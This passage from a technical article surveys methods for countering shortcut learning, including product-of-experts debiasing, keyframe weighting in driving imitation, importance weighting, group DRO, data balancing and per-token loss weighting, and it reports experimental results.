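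Clark and colleagues tested this by adding a token to the second sentence in each MultiNLI example. When the token named the correct label 80% of the time, the product worked well. They also tried a simple reweighting that gave each example a weight of 1 minus the probability that $b$ gave to the correct label. The reweighting did poorly when the token named the correct label only 3% of the time and so mainly ruled out one of the three labels. They take this as a sign that reweighting needs at least a few examples without the bias.

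Yet 3% of the examples broke the pattern. Independence weights would have given each of them about 16 times the weight of each other example, while the simple rule gave them less than twice the weight. The choice of weights therefore seems to explain the failure better than a lack of counterexamples does.

The product can also make the main model overcorrect for the bias. In another test, a second token showed whether the first was informative or random. When the first token was random, the main model gave the label it indicated a probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%, because the model had learned to cancel out the bias-only model. Clark and colleagues then let the main model learn how much weight to give $b$ for each example, which raised the probability to 34.5%.

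Researchers still use the method. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses the bias-only model's confidence to adjust how it combines that model with the main one. It also mentions earlier work in which filtering out biased examples beat reweighting on some test sets but left less training data.

### Moments when copying fails

In imitation learning, the expert's previous action is always available in training, but copying it is sometimes wrong. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give those moments more weight:

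1. Train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone.
2. Measure its squared error on every frame.
3. Give frames with a large error more weight.
4. Train the actual policy on the weighted frames.

In the earlier red-light example, a policy that copies the previous action is wrong on one frame in 399, or 0.25%. A policy that responds to the light but is wrong on 1% of frames has a higher loss, so ordinary training favours the copying policy. If the frame where the light turns green counts ten times as much as the others, the copying policy's weighted error rises to about 2.5%, while the other policy's stays near 1% if its errors are spread evenly.

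Wen and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on its hardest standard task with dense traffic. The table shows the share of trips completed.

| Training method | Speed supplied | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| With past observations | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| With past observations, hidden at random in training | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| With past observations, keyframes weighted | 43.4% | 36.8% |

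When the policy was given its speed, weighting only brought its performance back to that of a policy without past observations. Weighting had a clear advantage when the policy had to infer its speed from past observations. Cue dropout barely helped in either case. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* later reported better results in CARLA from changing the network's design.

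The weights need tuning, because when they were too steep, the policy fitted ordinary frames so poorly that it sometimes failed to stay in its lane. Wen and colleagues also warn that the method could give large weights to recording errors, since past actions can't predict those either.

### Objections to reweighting

The best-known objection is that weighting the examples may have little lasting effect on large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. This changed the networks' predictions early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats some of these experiments and reaches the same conclusion.

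The logistic loss shows why. If the correct label leads by a large score $m$, the loss is about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by 99 gives

$$99\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-4.6)},$$

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the lead by 4.6. A network that fits every example can keep increasing its leads, and a fixed difference of 4.6 eventually makes little difference.

Limiting the size of the network's parameters, or stopping training early, keeps the correct class's lead over the others small enough for the example weights to matter. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Group DRO also has little effect when the network fits almost every training example. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both reached that point, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With a much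 stronger penalty on large parameters, Sagawa and colleagues raised group DRO's score to 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation of why the effect of weighting fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect how well a network generalises when training stops after a finite number of steps. The fading should matter most when developers fine-tune for many passes over a small dataset, and less in pretraining, where most texts are used only a few times.

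Another objection is that complex methods may be unnecessary. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing classes or groups matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and added no settings to tune. MultiNLI is a partial exception, since the balanced subset in the table scored well below group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups more weight there, they got 64.8%, below the 66.4% from ordinary training.

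Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. For example, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds when Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, but 62.5% when they chose by average accuracy. With only 119 labelled validation images, it still reached 86.9%.

Even a small set may be hard to obtain. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared remedies for image classifiers with little data and very strong shortcuts. The validation data had too few examples from the smallest groups to choose settings reliably, and an automated tool for finding the groups performed poorly. The most consistent remedy added edited images that broke the correlation, which creates new counterexamples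 instead of giving more weight to existing ones.

Labels are easier to get for many training-only cues. The training program can record how much padding is visible in each draw, and a robot's recordings contain its past actions. Developers can also choose settings by testing the model without the cue, as in actual use.

### Balanced data for language models

Recent tests suggest that balancing also works for larger language models. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* compares six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to judge solutions to maths problems, with an added opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct", as the shortcut. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the shortcut. In the biased training data, one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples of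 one class and 5% of the other. The test data reversed this pattern.

The scores below show how often a model ranked a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training | Maths solutions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Biased data | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Biased data, predictions averaged over edited inputs | 0.676 | 0.945 |
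| Balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

The models already followed the stated opinion on maths problems before fine-tuning, so the biased data explain little of that failure. The method in the third row needs no retraining. It rewrites each input with every value of the shortcut and averages the model's predictions across these versions. It matched balanced training on occupations but not on maths.

Balancing one cue can make a model worse elsewhere. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights the training data of reward models, which score answers to help train language models. It calculates which changes to the example weights should reduce a bias most. In a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by 14.2 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the less appealing style. The same example weights helped smaller and larger models from the same family but caused a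 large drop on questions that test whether a model refuses too often. In one model trained with them, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 57.9% on hard comparisons but fell from 87.7% to 71.7% on easy ones, and the overall score fell slightly.

### Weighting positions

All the methods above weight whole examples, which for a robot are single frames. In a text model, developers can also weight individual positions within an answer:

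$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i v_i\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss at position $i$ and $v_i$ its weight. A loss mask sets some of these weights to zero. Like a loss mask, a lower weight on padding does not hide it from the model.

Lowering the weights may not change much else late in training either. In the earlier example with 100 answer tokens and 300 padding tokens, padding fills three quarters of the positions but contributes only 1.5% of the loss. It would matter more early on, while the model is still learning to expect padding at late positions.

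*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) presents a method that chooses which answer tokens to reveal in the input, then weights the loss at the positions that stay masked. The method excludes padding and special tokens from the prediction targets.

*GIFT* (2025) gives each token its own masking rate. Raising a token's rate makes it more often a target and less often visible to other positions, which can also limit its use as a cue. VoidPadding, by Liu and colleagues, is the extreme case because it always masks the end token.

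Under teacher forcing, the closest equivalent to keyframe weighting would be giving more weight to tokens that the shortcut can't predict. In the path-star task, the token to weight is the first node after the start. But a model trained on that node alone stayed at chance, because finding it still required the whole search. By contrast, extra weight helps a driving policy respond to a green light because the light's colour is easy to learn once it affects the loss.
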